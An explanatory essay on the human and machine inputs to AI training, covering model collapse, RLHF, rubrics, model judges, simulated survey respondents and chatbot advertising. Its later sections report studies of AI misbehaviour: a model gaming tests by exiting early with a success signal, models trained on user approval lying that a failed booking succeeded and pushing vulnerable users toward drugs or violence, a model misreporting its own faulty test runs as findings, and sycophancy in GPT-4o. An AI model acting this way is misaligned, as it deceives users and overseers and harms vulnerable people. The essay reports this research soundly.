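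Suppose a program estimates the spread of people's heights from a sample of 100, invents 100 new heights from that estimate, then repeats the process using the invented heights as its sample. Small samples tend to miss extremes, so the simplest estimate of the variance (a measure of spread) is on average 1 percent too low in every round. After 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of what it was, and very few of the invented heights are very tall or very short. The same thing happens to rare words, unusual opinions and minor languages.

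*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, for bell-curve data, when each generation's output completely replaces the previous data, the lower limit on the distance from the original grows at first with the square of the number of generations. The paper also reports that keeping even 1 percent real data changes this result.

Developers have no reason to throw their original data away. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the human data and all earlier outputs when they added each new model's output, and the error leveled off. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey of later work, calls collapse inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data but cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable.

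Recent work replaces some of that real data with verified synthetic data. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a program generates a large pool of instructions, picks a small set of them, and has a strong labeler supply verified answers. It adds these to all the data verified in earlier rounds and to an initial set, such as human data. It then retrains the original base model on the total, rather than the latest model, so each new model does not directly inherit its predecessor's mistakes.

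Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists definitions that range from any increase in error to the loss of rare cases or the appearance of invented ones. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), which studies models that learn from one another's outputs, compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a model could count as collapsed while still improving.

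Model collapse shows that training needs human writing, but that writing can be old, so it doesn't prove that AI will always need human writers, as people sometimes assume. A company that keeps a clean archive from 2021 can mix it into the training data for every later model. New human text matters for what the archive lacks, and it is getting harder to separate from AI-written pages.

### Learning from stronger models and from experience

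Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Those probabilities carry more information than the single word a human author chose. Kim and colleagues distilled a group of eight models into one model an eighth of the group's size, and it kept 83 percent of the benefit. They also trained a student the same size as its teacher, and it reached a lower loss than the teacher.

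Their teachers were their own models, but a company can also use a competitor's model as the teacher if it can get enough of that model's answers. The company then gains much of what the competitor's model learned from people, without holding those people's text. An author who refuses to let the company use a book has little protection if the competitor has already trained on it.

A system that learns from experience can go beyond what people have written down. DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry trained entirely on synthetic geometry problems. Language models now do something similar when they attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that pass an automatic check. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems to train its R1 model to reason, and that the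 model generated trillions of tokens attempting them, on the order of 100,000 for every human-made token.

People still supplied the problems, so Epoch AI expects hard problems with easily checked answers to become more valuable, especially in commercially important fields. But the amounts are small, and a model that can solve hard problems can probably learn to pose them. Where no automatic check exists, developers can have another model judge the attempts, but how well this works is much less certain.

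Real environments are slower than simulated ones but contain things that nobody has put into a simulation. An AI system can run a laboratory experiment, deploy software and see whether it fails, or learn from the messages users send. It can learn from a failed experiment even if no person was present. Villalobos and colleagues think learning from real environments will probably become necessary if AI is to surpass human knowledge of the real world.

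### What still needs living people

News is the clearest case of data that no archive can supply. A model that finished training in March can't give the result of an April election unless someone or something has recorded it. Machines can record a lot of news, including share prices, rainfall and football scores, but they can't easily find out why a minister resigned or what a prisoner saw, because somebody has to decide to tell them. The need for news will last as long as people do things worth knowing about, but it may support very few reporters, because one good account can serve every model. Epoch AI also points out that developers have less reason to collect material that a model can look up with a search tool. In that case, the publisher is selling access, which it can cut off.

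Skilled work has left a poorer record than news. An accountant's final report may be on file, but not the order in which the accountant opened the ledgers or the hunch that led to the missing invoice. To capture these details, a company can record people's screens as they work or pay them to explain each step as they carry out a task. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe a growing trade in such commissioned material, in which experts produce data that no existing dataset contains.

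I would expect this need to fade task by task.

Recordings of one accountant's work can train every copy of a model, and once the model handles ordinary cases, it can practice on invented ledgers with known errors. New software and tax rules will create gaps in its training, but a capable model can read the rules and try the software itself. Recordings of people should stay useful longest where mistakes are serious and the work is hard to simulate, as in surgery or a difficult negotiation.

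Robots need records of movement, which the web mostly lacks. Web pages and videos show how to fold a shirt, but they don't record how hard the fingers press or what the hand does when the cloth slips. People can supply these records by steering a robot remotely or by wearing cameras and sensors while they do chores. Simulation replaces part of this data, but cloth, food and other soft materials are hard to simulate accurately. The need for demonstrations will probably fall sharply once robots work well enough to use, because every robot in a warehouse or kitchen will then record its own successes and failures.

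AI systems also learn from scientific measurements. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, depended on databases of structures that researchers had worked out by experiment. Similar systems for other molecules will need similar databases, and for now building them takes people with specialist skills and equipment. Automated laboratories could take over much of the measuring, although someone must still build and supply them.

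Some records need a person as their subject, however good machines become. A robot may learn from simulations and other robots how to lift a patient out of bed, without a nurse to demonstrate, but it has to learn from the patient whether the lift hurt.

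## Human feedback and grading, and their machine replacements

After pretraining, a model continues whatever text it receives. If someone types "How do I descale a kettle?", it may answer, or it may add more household questions, because web pages also contain lists of questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and then on judgments of its own answers. People used to make almost all of these judgments, but machines now make many of them, and how well they do so depends heavily on the task.

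### Learning from comparisons

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF with about 40 contractors to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

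The model first writes several answers to the same prompt. They differ because it draws each token at random according to its predicted probabilities. A contractor then ranks the answers, four to nine at a time in OpenAI's case. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Rankings are easier to combine than marks out of ten, because one rater's 6 may be another's 8.

The developers use these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns the numbers for two answers into the probability that a person will prefer the first:

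P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose someone asks whether to stop taking blood pressure tablets that cause dizziness. Answer A is to call the doctor first, and answer B is to stop at once. The untrained reward model gives A 0.4 and B 1.2, so the formula puts A's chance of being picked at 1 / (1 + e^0.8), or 31 percent. The rater picks A. The penalty for that prediction is −ln(0.31), or about 1.17. It would have been 0.37 if the rater had picked B. Training lowers the penalty by raising A's score and lowering B's. If each score moves by 0.345, A rises to 0.745, B falls to 0.855, and A's chance of being picked rises to 47 percent. In practice, training adjusts the network's parameters rather than the two scores, so it also changes the scores of similar answers, which is how a reward model learns to score answers that nobody has rated.

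The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the reward model can learn that A is better than B, but not whether either answer is good. The size of the difference depends on the share of raters who prefer an answer, not on how much it matters to them. If 70 percent of raters prefer one answer, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.7 / 0.3), about 0.85, whether the other answer is slightly dull or would put someone in the hospital.

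Raters disagree a lot even on ordinary prompts. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Sometimes no set of scores can represent a group's preferences. If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The formula's best fit gives all three answers the same score, which matches none of the raters' rankings.

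### Training against the reward

The developers now have the model write new answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They also subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets its weight. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

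If two answers were equally likely before training and their scores differ by 0.8, then by the Bradley–Terry formula 69 percent of people prefer the higher-scoring one. With β at 1, the trained model gives that answer 69 percent of the time, which matches the split among the raters. With β at 0.2, it gives that answer 98 percent of the time, and the answer preferred by nearly a third of people appears only 2 percent of the time.

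A reward model is a proxy for human judgment, so optimizing too hard against it can make answers worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimized answers against the smaller models. The large model's score for those answers rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising. To limit this, developers can stop optimizing early or collect new comparisons on the latest answers.

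RLHF still worked very well. Evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A reward model is already a machine replacement for a rater. OpenAI trained its own on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, and it could then score any number of answers without anyone reading them. Later methods such as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) drop the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons. Human raters, machines or users pressing buttons in a finished product can supply these comparisons.

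### Rubrics and training environments

A rubric, a written list of criteria, can cover any answer to the same question, while a comparison covers only two. For *HealthBench* (Arora and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had 262 physicians write rubrics for 5,000 conversations about health, with 48,562 distinct criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points.

A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms, and −8 for suggesting heartburn tablets and a wait. An answer that suggests both the ambulance and the tablets gets 2 of the 15 available points, or 13 percent. If a physician spends two hours writing the rubric and a training run produces 1,000 answers to the question, those two hours replace about 83 hours of reading, at five minutes an answer. The answers still have to be graded against the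 rubric, and another model nearly always does this.

Training environments reduce human grading in the same way for longer tasks. An environment is a simulated workplace with a task, some tools and a way to grade the result. For example, a developer might build a copy of an airline's booking system, fill it with invented passengers, and ask a model to move a family of four to a later flight within a budget. A program then checks whether the final booking records are correct, so the person who designed the task has in effect graded every attempt in advance.

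However, a task stops being useful for training once the model always succeeds at it. In DeepSeek's training method for R1, the model attempts each task several times, and each attempt's training signal depends on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need tasks that the current model sometimes fails, and last year's tasks are often too easy.

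### AI feedback under written principles

The most direct replacement for a human rater is a model that makes the same comparison. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) introduced the best-known version in *Constitutional AI*. They gave a model a short list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful response. The model answered a provocative prompt, criticized its answer against one of the principles, and rewrote it. They trained the model on the rewritten answers. The model then produced pairs of answers, and a model picked the better of each pair according to a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices, as they would on human ones. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, but for harmlessness they only wrote the principles.

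In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Google researchers Lee and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI feedback could replace human feedback. They trained one summarizing model on human comparisons and another on AI comparisons. The AI's choices matched people's about 78 percent of the time. Human evaluators then compared each model's summaries with those of a baseline trained on neither set of comparisons. They preferred the human-trained model's summaries 73 percent of the time and the AI-trained model's 71 percent of the time. When they compared the two trained models directly, they preferred each equally often. Lee and colleagues estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

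Proposals for AI safety research are much harder to judge than summaries. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write such proposals and recruited experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Their preferences agreed only 53 percent of the time before discussion. After discussion, agreement was 68 percent on judgments the researchers felt strongly confident about. Some of the gain came from correcting plain misreadings. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between the two pairs, which had held separate discussions, so the gain doesn't simply reflect partners persuading each other.

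They then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 comparisons with an estimated human agreement of 77 percent. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, matched the researchers' choices 60 percent of the time. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it.

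Two other studies had models choose between two responses. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge chatbot answers and compared its choices with those of human experts. OpenAI's GDPval test draws on about 1,300 work tasks from 44 occupations, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). Expert graders compared AI work with human work, and OpenAI built an automatic grader for 220 of the tasks.

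| Material | Model agrees with people | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers, 2023 (Zheng and colleagues) | 85% | 81% |
| Office work, 2025 (OpenAI) | 66% | 71% |
| Research proposals, 2026 (Baig and colleagues) | 60% | 77% |

The three studies count ties and choose pairs differently, so small differences between rows mean little. But the judges in the later rows were far stronger models than GPT-4, and they still agreed with people less often because the material was harder to judge. A high agreement rate on chatbot answers is therefore poor evidence of how well a model will grade a legal brief or a plan for an experiment.

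### How model judges go wrong

Agreement rates can also overstate how well a model judges. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) checked a pilot of their own design test, which had 250 pairs judged by three experts. The item the experts preferred was listed first in almost every pair, so a program that always picked the first item would have scored 95.6 percent, and one that looked only for a telltale word in the file names would have scored 91.2 percent. Even with the order shuffled, all five models they tested scored 100 percent on the book, brand and technology pairs, which were too easy to show which model was the better judge.

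*DesignTaste* (2026), a test of web and graphic design by AI, cites Zheng and colleagues for three biases in model judges: they favor an answer because of the order in which it is shown, because it is longer, or because they wrote it. Developers can correct the first by showing each pair in both orders and the second by adjusting for length. Self-preference is harder to remove. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models better at recognizing their own writing favored it more strongly, and that training a model to recognize its writing increased the bias. A company that grades a new model with an older model from the same family may therefore be rewarding the writing style the two share.

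Using a competitor's model as the judge only partly helps, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

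Suppose three judges each make a mistake on 10 percent of answers and the majority decides. The majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent, and 10 percent of the time if they all make the same mistakes. In the second case, the extra two judges don't improve accuracy and give a false impression of consensus. Human raters share errors too, but their errors are less likely to match those of the model they are grading.

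### Models that apply rubrics

Grading an answer against a rubric is easier than deciding which answer is better, because an expert has already decided what matters. For HealthBench, OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's judgments of whether answers met given criteria with physicians' judgments. The model matched the physicians' judgments better than the average physician did in five of seven areas of medicine and communication.

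The savings are largest when the work takes a long time to read. In another OpenAI test, AI agents tried to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers. The papers' authors helped write the rubrics, which had 8,316 items in total. An expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand. A model graded one for about $66. Compared with human grades, the model's grades scored 0.83 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

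RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* found that models graded best when given the whole rubric at once, ahead of methods that split it into separate criteria or used software to tune the instructions. The paper compared five ways of having a model apply a rubric, using five models and four sets of work that experts had graded. RAND still describes bias and poor agreement with experts as general problems for model graders, especially in specialized scientific fields and where safety is at stake.

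Rubrics are proxies too, and they leave things out, so an answer can satisfy a checklist and still be poor work. Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and supplied many examples of its house style. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the result was cluttered and crammed with information, whereas an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart. An expert can add "not cluttered" to the rubric afterward, but then a model has to decide what counts as clutter, which takes the kind of judgment the rubric was meant to make unnecessary.

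### Rewards from automatic checks

A verifiable reward needs no judge, because a program compares a number with the right answer, runs software tests, or checks each step of a formal proof. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1, with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. The share of problems it solved on the first try in a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. DeepSeek avoided reward models for this training because it expected R1-Zero to learn to exploit them.

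Each check takes a few seconds of computing or less, so the price of grading hardly limits how many attempts a model can learn from. A proof checker is also more reliable than a human referee at checking whether a proof is valid. But it can't check whether the theorem was worth proving, or whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

Software tests are less reliable than proof checkers, and studies have found that they can reject correct code and accept code that isn't ready to use. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 programmers review 1,699 problems from SWE-bench, a popular benchmark in which models repair real software. The programmers flagged 61 percent because the tests might reject a correct repair. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model passed the projects' tests on 38 percent of the tasks,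 but none of the passing work that METR reviewed could be merged without changes. It had problems that the tests did not cover, such as missing documentation and poor code quality.

Training makes these gaps worse, because a model that finds a way to pass without doing the work still receives the full reward. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model in training had learned to make a program exit early with a success signal, so the tests never ran. Someone had to notice this and repair the environment. A human rater who read the code would have rejected it at once, but would have been far too slow to check every attempt.

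Many tasks have no automatic check. No existing program can tell, for example, whether an animation would satisfy a client. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects. Its tasks mostly call for images, audio and other media, and human raters compare each result with the freelancer's original.

### Two tests of judgment

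Two results from late 2026 seem to conflict on how much models still need human judgment. In October, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 was better than human experts at choosing experiments. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six leading models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

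TasteVal sets eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem. They took the best expert attempt on each problem as the baseline and measured how much computing a model's experiments needed to match its score. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, so where the expert needed 40 hours on a chip, it would have needed about 17. A run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

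With only eight problems, the 95 percent interval for the multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The speed of improvement also depends on the measure. Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. One likely reason is that experiments bring diminishing returns, so a slightly better final score can take much more computing to achieve.

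Epoch's tasks came from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that in the October round, six models each got one attempt at each of 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and research planning, with about as much background as a new employee would have. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand. The leading models met 65 percent of the rubric items on average, and Hong and colleagues point out that all of that work would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of its test runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

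In the November round, which used newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra when graded by hand, although the two were almost level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor on one task, analyzing a data center. But on research tasks, models tended to stop at their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to human work that Epoch rated higher. Failing to recognize better answers would explain why they didn't revise further, and if a company used such a model as a judge, training would push new models toward the same habits.

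The results are compatible because the scores come from different sources. In TasteVal, each experiment produces a measurement, and the research problem has a score for how well the model did. The experts competed with the model but did not grade it. At Epoch, a person had to decide whether a chart was clear or a research plan was worth following. Baig and colleagues' proposals are harder still for a model, since it had to judge them without seeing any experiment run. Models have overtaken experts on tasks where a measurement or a program gives a quick, clear answer, but they still trail experts where people have to supply the answer.

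Epoch's result covers only a small number of tasks at one organization. The organization's staff both set the standard and applied it, so some of the lost points may reflect house style. But employers also set and apply their own standards, and a model that can't learn the house style from examples still needs someone to correct it.

### Fewer grades and harder tasks

Human grading is disappearing from routine work. Scale AI, which sells annotation work, uses model judges to replace or supplement human effort in several of its own evaluations. Epoch removed a basic chart task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

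The work left for people is harder and comes before a model has answered anything. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. Fourteen specialized suppliers helped make just 206 tasks for it. The researchers chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable and skipped industries such as real estate. A model stops learning from a task once it always succeeds at it, so developers should keep needing new tasks as long as models improve and experts can still write problems that models fail.

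Harder tasks also make human grades less reliable, which limits how far this can go. Baig and colleagues needed four researchers for each set of proposals, a round of discussion and two filters to obtain 92 comparisons on which people mostly agreed. Past some level of difficulty, experts disagree so much that little can be learned from their grades, and it is more useful for them to find out why they disagree. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap on their test. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one of its authors was less sure that such progress would spread to other tasks. The author argued that if training on one hard-to-verify task carried over easily to others, models would already be much stronger than they are.

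People will also need to check the machine judges for as long as companies want to know whether those judges agree with people. A company needs only about 1,500 human grades to estimate a judge's agreement rate to within 2 percentage points when the true rate is 80 percent, whether the judge goes on to grade a million answers or a billion. It needs a new sample when the judge or the kind of task changes, so demand for these grades grows with the variety of work AI does and hardly at all with the amount.

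## Preferences and attention: inputs tied to people themselves

Companies check machine judges against human grades because a good answer is often just one that people want. Some writers therefore expect people to still have work after machines surpass them at everything else. Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar, who study marketing and innovation at King's College London, argued this in a 2023 *Scientific American* opinion article, "AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity."

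### The last job

Tuncdogan and Acar list skills in which AI has caught up with people, from chess to reading chest X-rays, and argue that it will eventually catch up in every ordinary occupation. They expect the last occupation left to be "human feedback provider", a person who helps AI understand what people want and when. In their example, an AI works out how much salt to put in each mouthful of someone's dinner, and has to experiment on the person eating because no cookbook contains the answer. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Your future job will be to keep AI on task*, similarly expects that people will always be comparatively good at knowing what they want.

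The argument is attractive because it doesn't require people to beat machines at any task. A better taster can't replace a diner in the way that a better surgeon can replace a surgeon, because the meal is meant to please that particular diner.

Even so, Tuncdogan and Acar call this the last job and concede that no job can survive once a computer understands people completely. The paid job could end much earlier, because a company will stop asking people what they want as soon as a model's guess is good enough for the decision at hand.

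### Simulated respondents

Researchers test such guesses by having a language model answer survey questions as a particular person would, then comparing its answers with the person's own. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. They gave a model each transcript and asked it 177 questions from a long-running national survey. The model picked the person's own answer 69 percent of the time. When people took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answers 81 percent of the time, so the model matched their answers about 85 percent as often as they did themselves.

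Much of that accuracy came from very little information. The model still reached 79 percent on this scale when the researchers deleted four-fifths of each transcript. A 2026 revision of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* reports 83 percent with interviews, 82 percent with earlier survey answers, and only 86 percent with both.

Results are worse on unfamiliar questions. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a simulated twin of each participant by giving a model the person's answers to more than 500 questions. The participants and their twins then completed 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article. Each twin's answer was scored by its distance from the person's real answer, so answering 6 instead of 5 on a seven-point scale counted as 83 percent accurate. Random answers would have scored 63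 percent on this measure. The twins were barely more accurate than the same model with no information about the person.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on data from a Dutch panel that has questioned the same households for years. The models received each person's older answers and had to predict the later ones. They did best on questions that nearly everyone answers alike, and worst on subjective questions and on people with unusual views.

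| Study | Real people compared | Accuracy with detailed personal data | Accuracy with less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 1,052 | 85% of people's own consistency | 71% with basic demographics |
| Peng and colleagues | 1,784 | 74.8%, scored by distance | 73.4% with no personal data |
| Jia and colleagues | 500 per task | Up to 53.6% exact matches | 47.8% with no personal data |

Scores can't be compared between rows, but the last two columns show how little a model's score improves with information about the individual. A model can score well using only information about what most people say. If nearly everyone likes chocolate more than liver, a model given only that fact will predict each person's answers to both questions well, but it can't identify which people like liver. Peng and colleagues measured how well the twins told people apart and found an average correlation of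 0.20, where 1 would be perfect. They compare this to the correlation between height and intelligence.

A manufacturer seldom needs to know what one shopper thinks, though, and models predict groups much better. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, simulated 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had rated new personal care products. When the researchers asked for a rating from 1 to 5, the models usually answered 3. The researchers then had the models describe in a sentence or two how likely they were to buy each product, and converted the text to a rating by comparing its meaning with five reference sentences. With this method, the simulated averages tracked the real ones 90 percent as closely as one half of the human panel tracked the other half. Some of the researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive,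 which would save money if the method worked.

Models can also predict how groups respond to an experiment. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) cites a test on 70 experiments with representative American samples, in which GPT-4 predicted 91 percent of the variation in average effects after correction for measurement error.

Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained a model on more than 12 million published survey results from about 40 countries, each showing how one group had answered one question. When a group differed from its country's average by more than sampling noise could explain, the model predicted the direction of the difference correctly 84 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 did so 83 percent of the time without this training. Claude Opus 5.5 was more accurate than Imam's model on questions that were new to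 that model, and moving about 3 in every 100 of Claude's predicted answers to another option would have matched the published result. Imam's company sells a product based on the trained model, so the comparison with Claude, if anything, goes against the company's interest.

These predictions start from the national result for the same question, which someone had to collect by asking people. Without that result, they can be badly wrong. Imam asked the trained model how passengers would respond to a planned metro closure, and it predicted that 45 percent would change their behavior, almost regardless of how long the delay was, which is a bad sign. A standard transport formula gave 9.3 percent. The closure hasn't happened yet, so neither figure can be checked. Peng and colleagues calculate that, on their new questions, the twins' average answer was about as far off as the average of ten real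 people's answers would be.

Simulated people are also too predictable. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with real respondents on 52 questions about attitudes, and found that a simulated person's view on one issue is a better guide to their other views than a real person's is. A company that relied on simulated respondents would tend to miss customers whose shopping doesn't match their politics.

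People remain the only source of new and unusual tastes, but revealing them may not amount to a job. Shoppers reveal new tastes whenever they buy or return something, and the shop records this without paying them.

### Who needs to know what people want

If an AI system remained poor at predicting what people want, it could find out only by asking them. It would have a reason to ask only if the answer could change what it did.

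A kitchen robot can make salty or mild soup for a diner who likes only one of them, with equal odds for each. The value of asking the diner is the robot's expected score if it asks minus its expected score if it guesses. If it scores 1 for soup the diner likes and 0 otherwise, guessing scores 0.5 on average and asking scores 1, so the question is worth 0.5. If its objective is to use as little salt as possible, it makes mild soup whatever the diner says, so the question is worth nothing. If its objective is revenue and the diner pays $4 for soup they like and nothing for soup they don't, the question is worth $2, but it is worth nothing if the diner has no money.

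Information about preferences is therefore valuable only to an optimizer whose objective already refers to people, directly or through something they control, such as their money. The need for that information can't explain why an optimizer would have such an objective. Anyone who argues that AI will look after people because it needs to learn what they want has assumed that it is trying to give them what they want. Tuncdogan and Acar make this assumption openly, since the last job they forecast is set in a utopian future in which AI works to maximize human happiness. Their forecast may be right if that future arrives, but it gives no reason to expect that it will.

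An interest in people's wishes doesn't have to be friendly either. Con artists, for example, study their victims' wishes more closely than most shopkeepers study their customers'.

A better version of the argument rests on authority instead of information. A perfect forecast of an election doesn't put anyone in office, because the law gives effect to ballots, not predictions. Likewise, a patient's consent matters even when the surgeon already knows what the patient will say. People can keep this kind of role however well machines predict them, but only while laws, institutions or the AI's own objective give their decisions effect.

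### How attention enters production

For now, many companies' objectives depend on people, because people's attention brings in revenue. Some users pay for a subscription to a chatbot they use often, and advertisers pay to reach the rest. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and helping to pay for the free version, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). More than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, so the ads were earning less than a dollar a year per user.

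ChatGPT's advertising business is growing quickly. It had 20,000 advertisers in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, and over 100,000 in October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

An advertiser can learn much more from a conversation than from a page view. Someone who plans a new kitchen over six messages may mention the budget, the deadline and a dislike of open shelves. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, to find matching ads. A language model also processes the chat and suggests candidate ads. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that the system tracks what the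 user wants across several messages and runs auctions for the ad space.

OpenAI runs ad selection separately from the system that writes the answers, so a fault in the ad service doesn't delay a reply. The company still earns more when people spend more time chatting.

A company can also train a model on its users' clicks, corrections and return visits, or use this data to choose between two versions of a model. The data is plentiful and costs almost nothing, which makes it a tempting substitute for paid graders.

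### Why rewarding approval rewards influence

Whether a user clicks thumbs-up depends on the quality of the answer, but also on the user's mood and beliefs and on what the user can see. Training on these clicks favors anything that makes a thumbs-up more likely.

Suppose 100 people ask whether their business plan is sound, and it isn't. Sixty would approve of an honest answer and 70 of a flattering one. The model starts out giving each answer half the time, and its reward is the share of users who approve. Under the formula for training against a reward, with the penalty weight β at 0.05, the model ends up flattering people 88 percent of the time, even if nobody at the company wants it to.

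Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs or violence, and the model learned to encourage those who would reward it for doing so.

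The model learned this even when only 2 percent of the therapy users were vulnerable. It identified them from their background descriptions and gave everyone else sensible advice, so a random check of its conversations would probably have missed the problem. Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training, which hardly helped. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

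The experiment made the targeting easier than it would be in practice, because another model had been instructed to write backgrounds for the vulnerable users that hinted they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It is unknown how common such users really are or how they would click. But long chat histories can contain similar hints, and a stronger model would be better at spotting them.

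Competition for an audience has a similar effect. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Although the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful, deceptive marketing rose 14 percent as sales rose 6.3 percent. On social media, disinformation nearly tripled as engagement rose 7.5 percent.

### The GPT-4o update

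OpenAI saw a milder version of this in a real product. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

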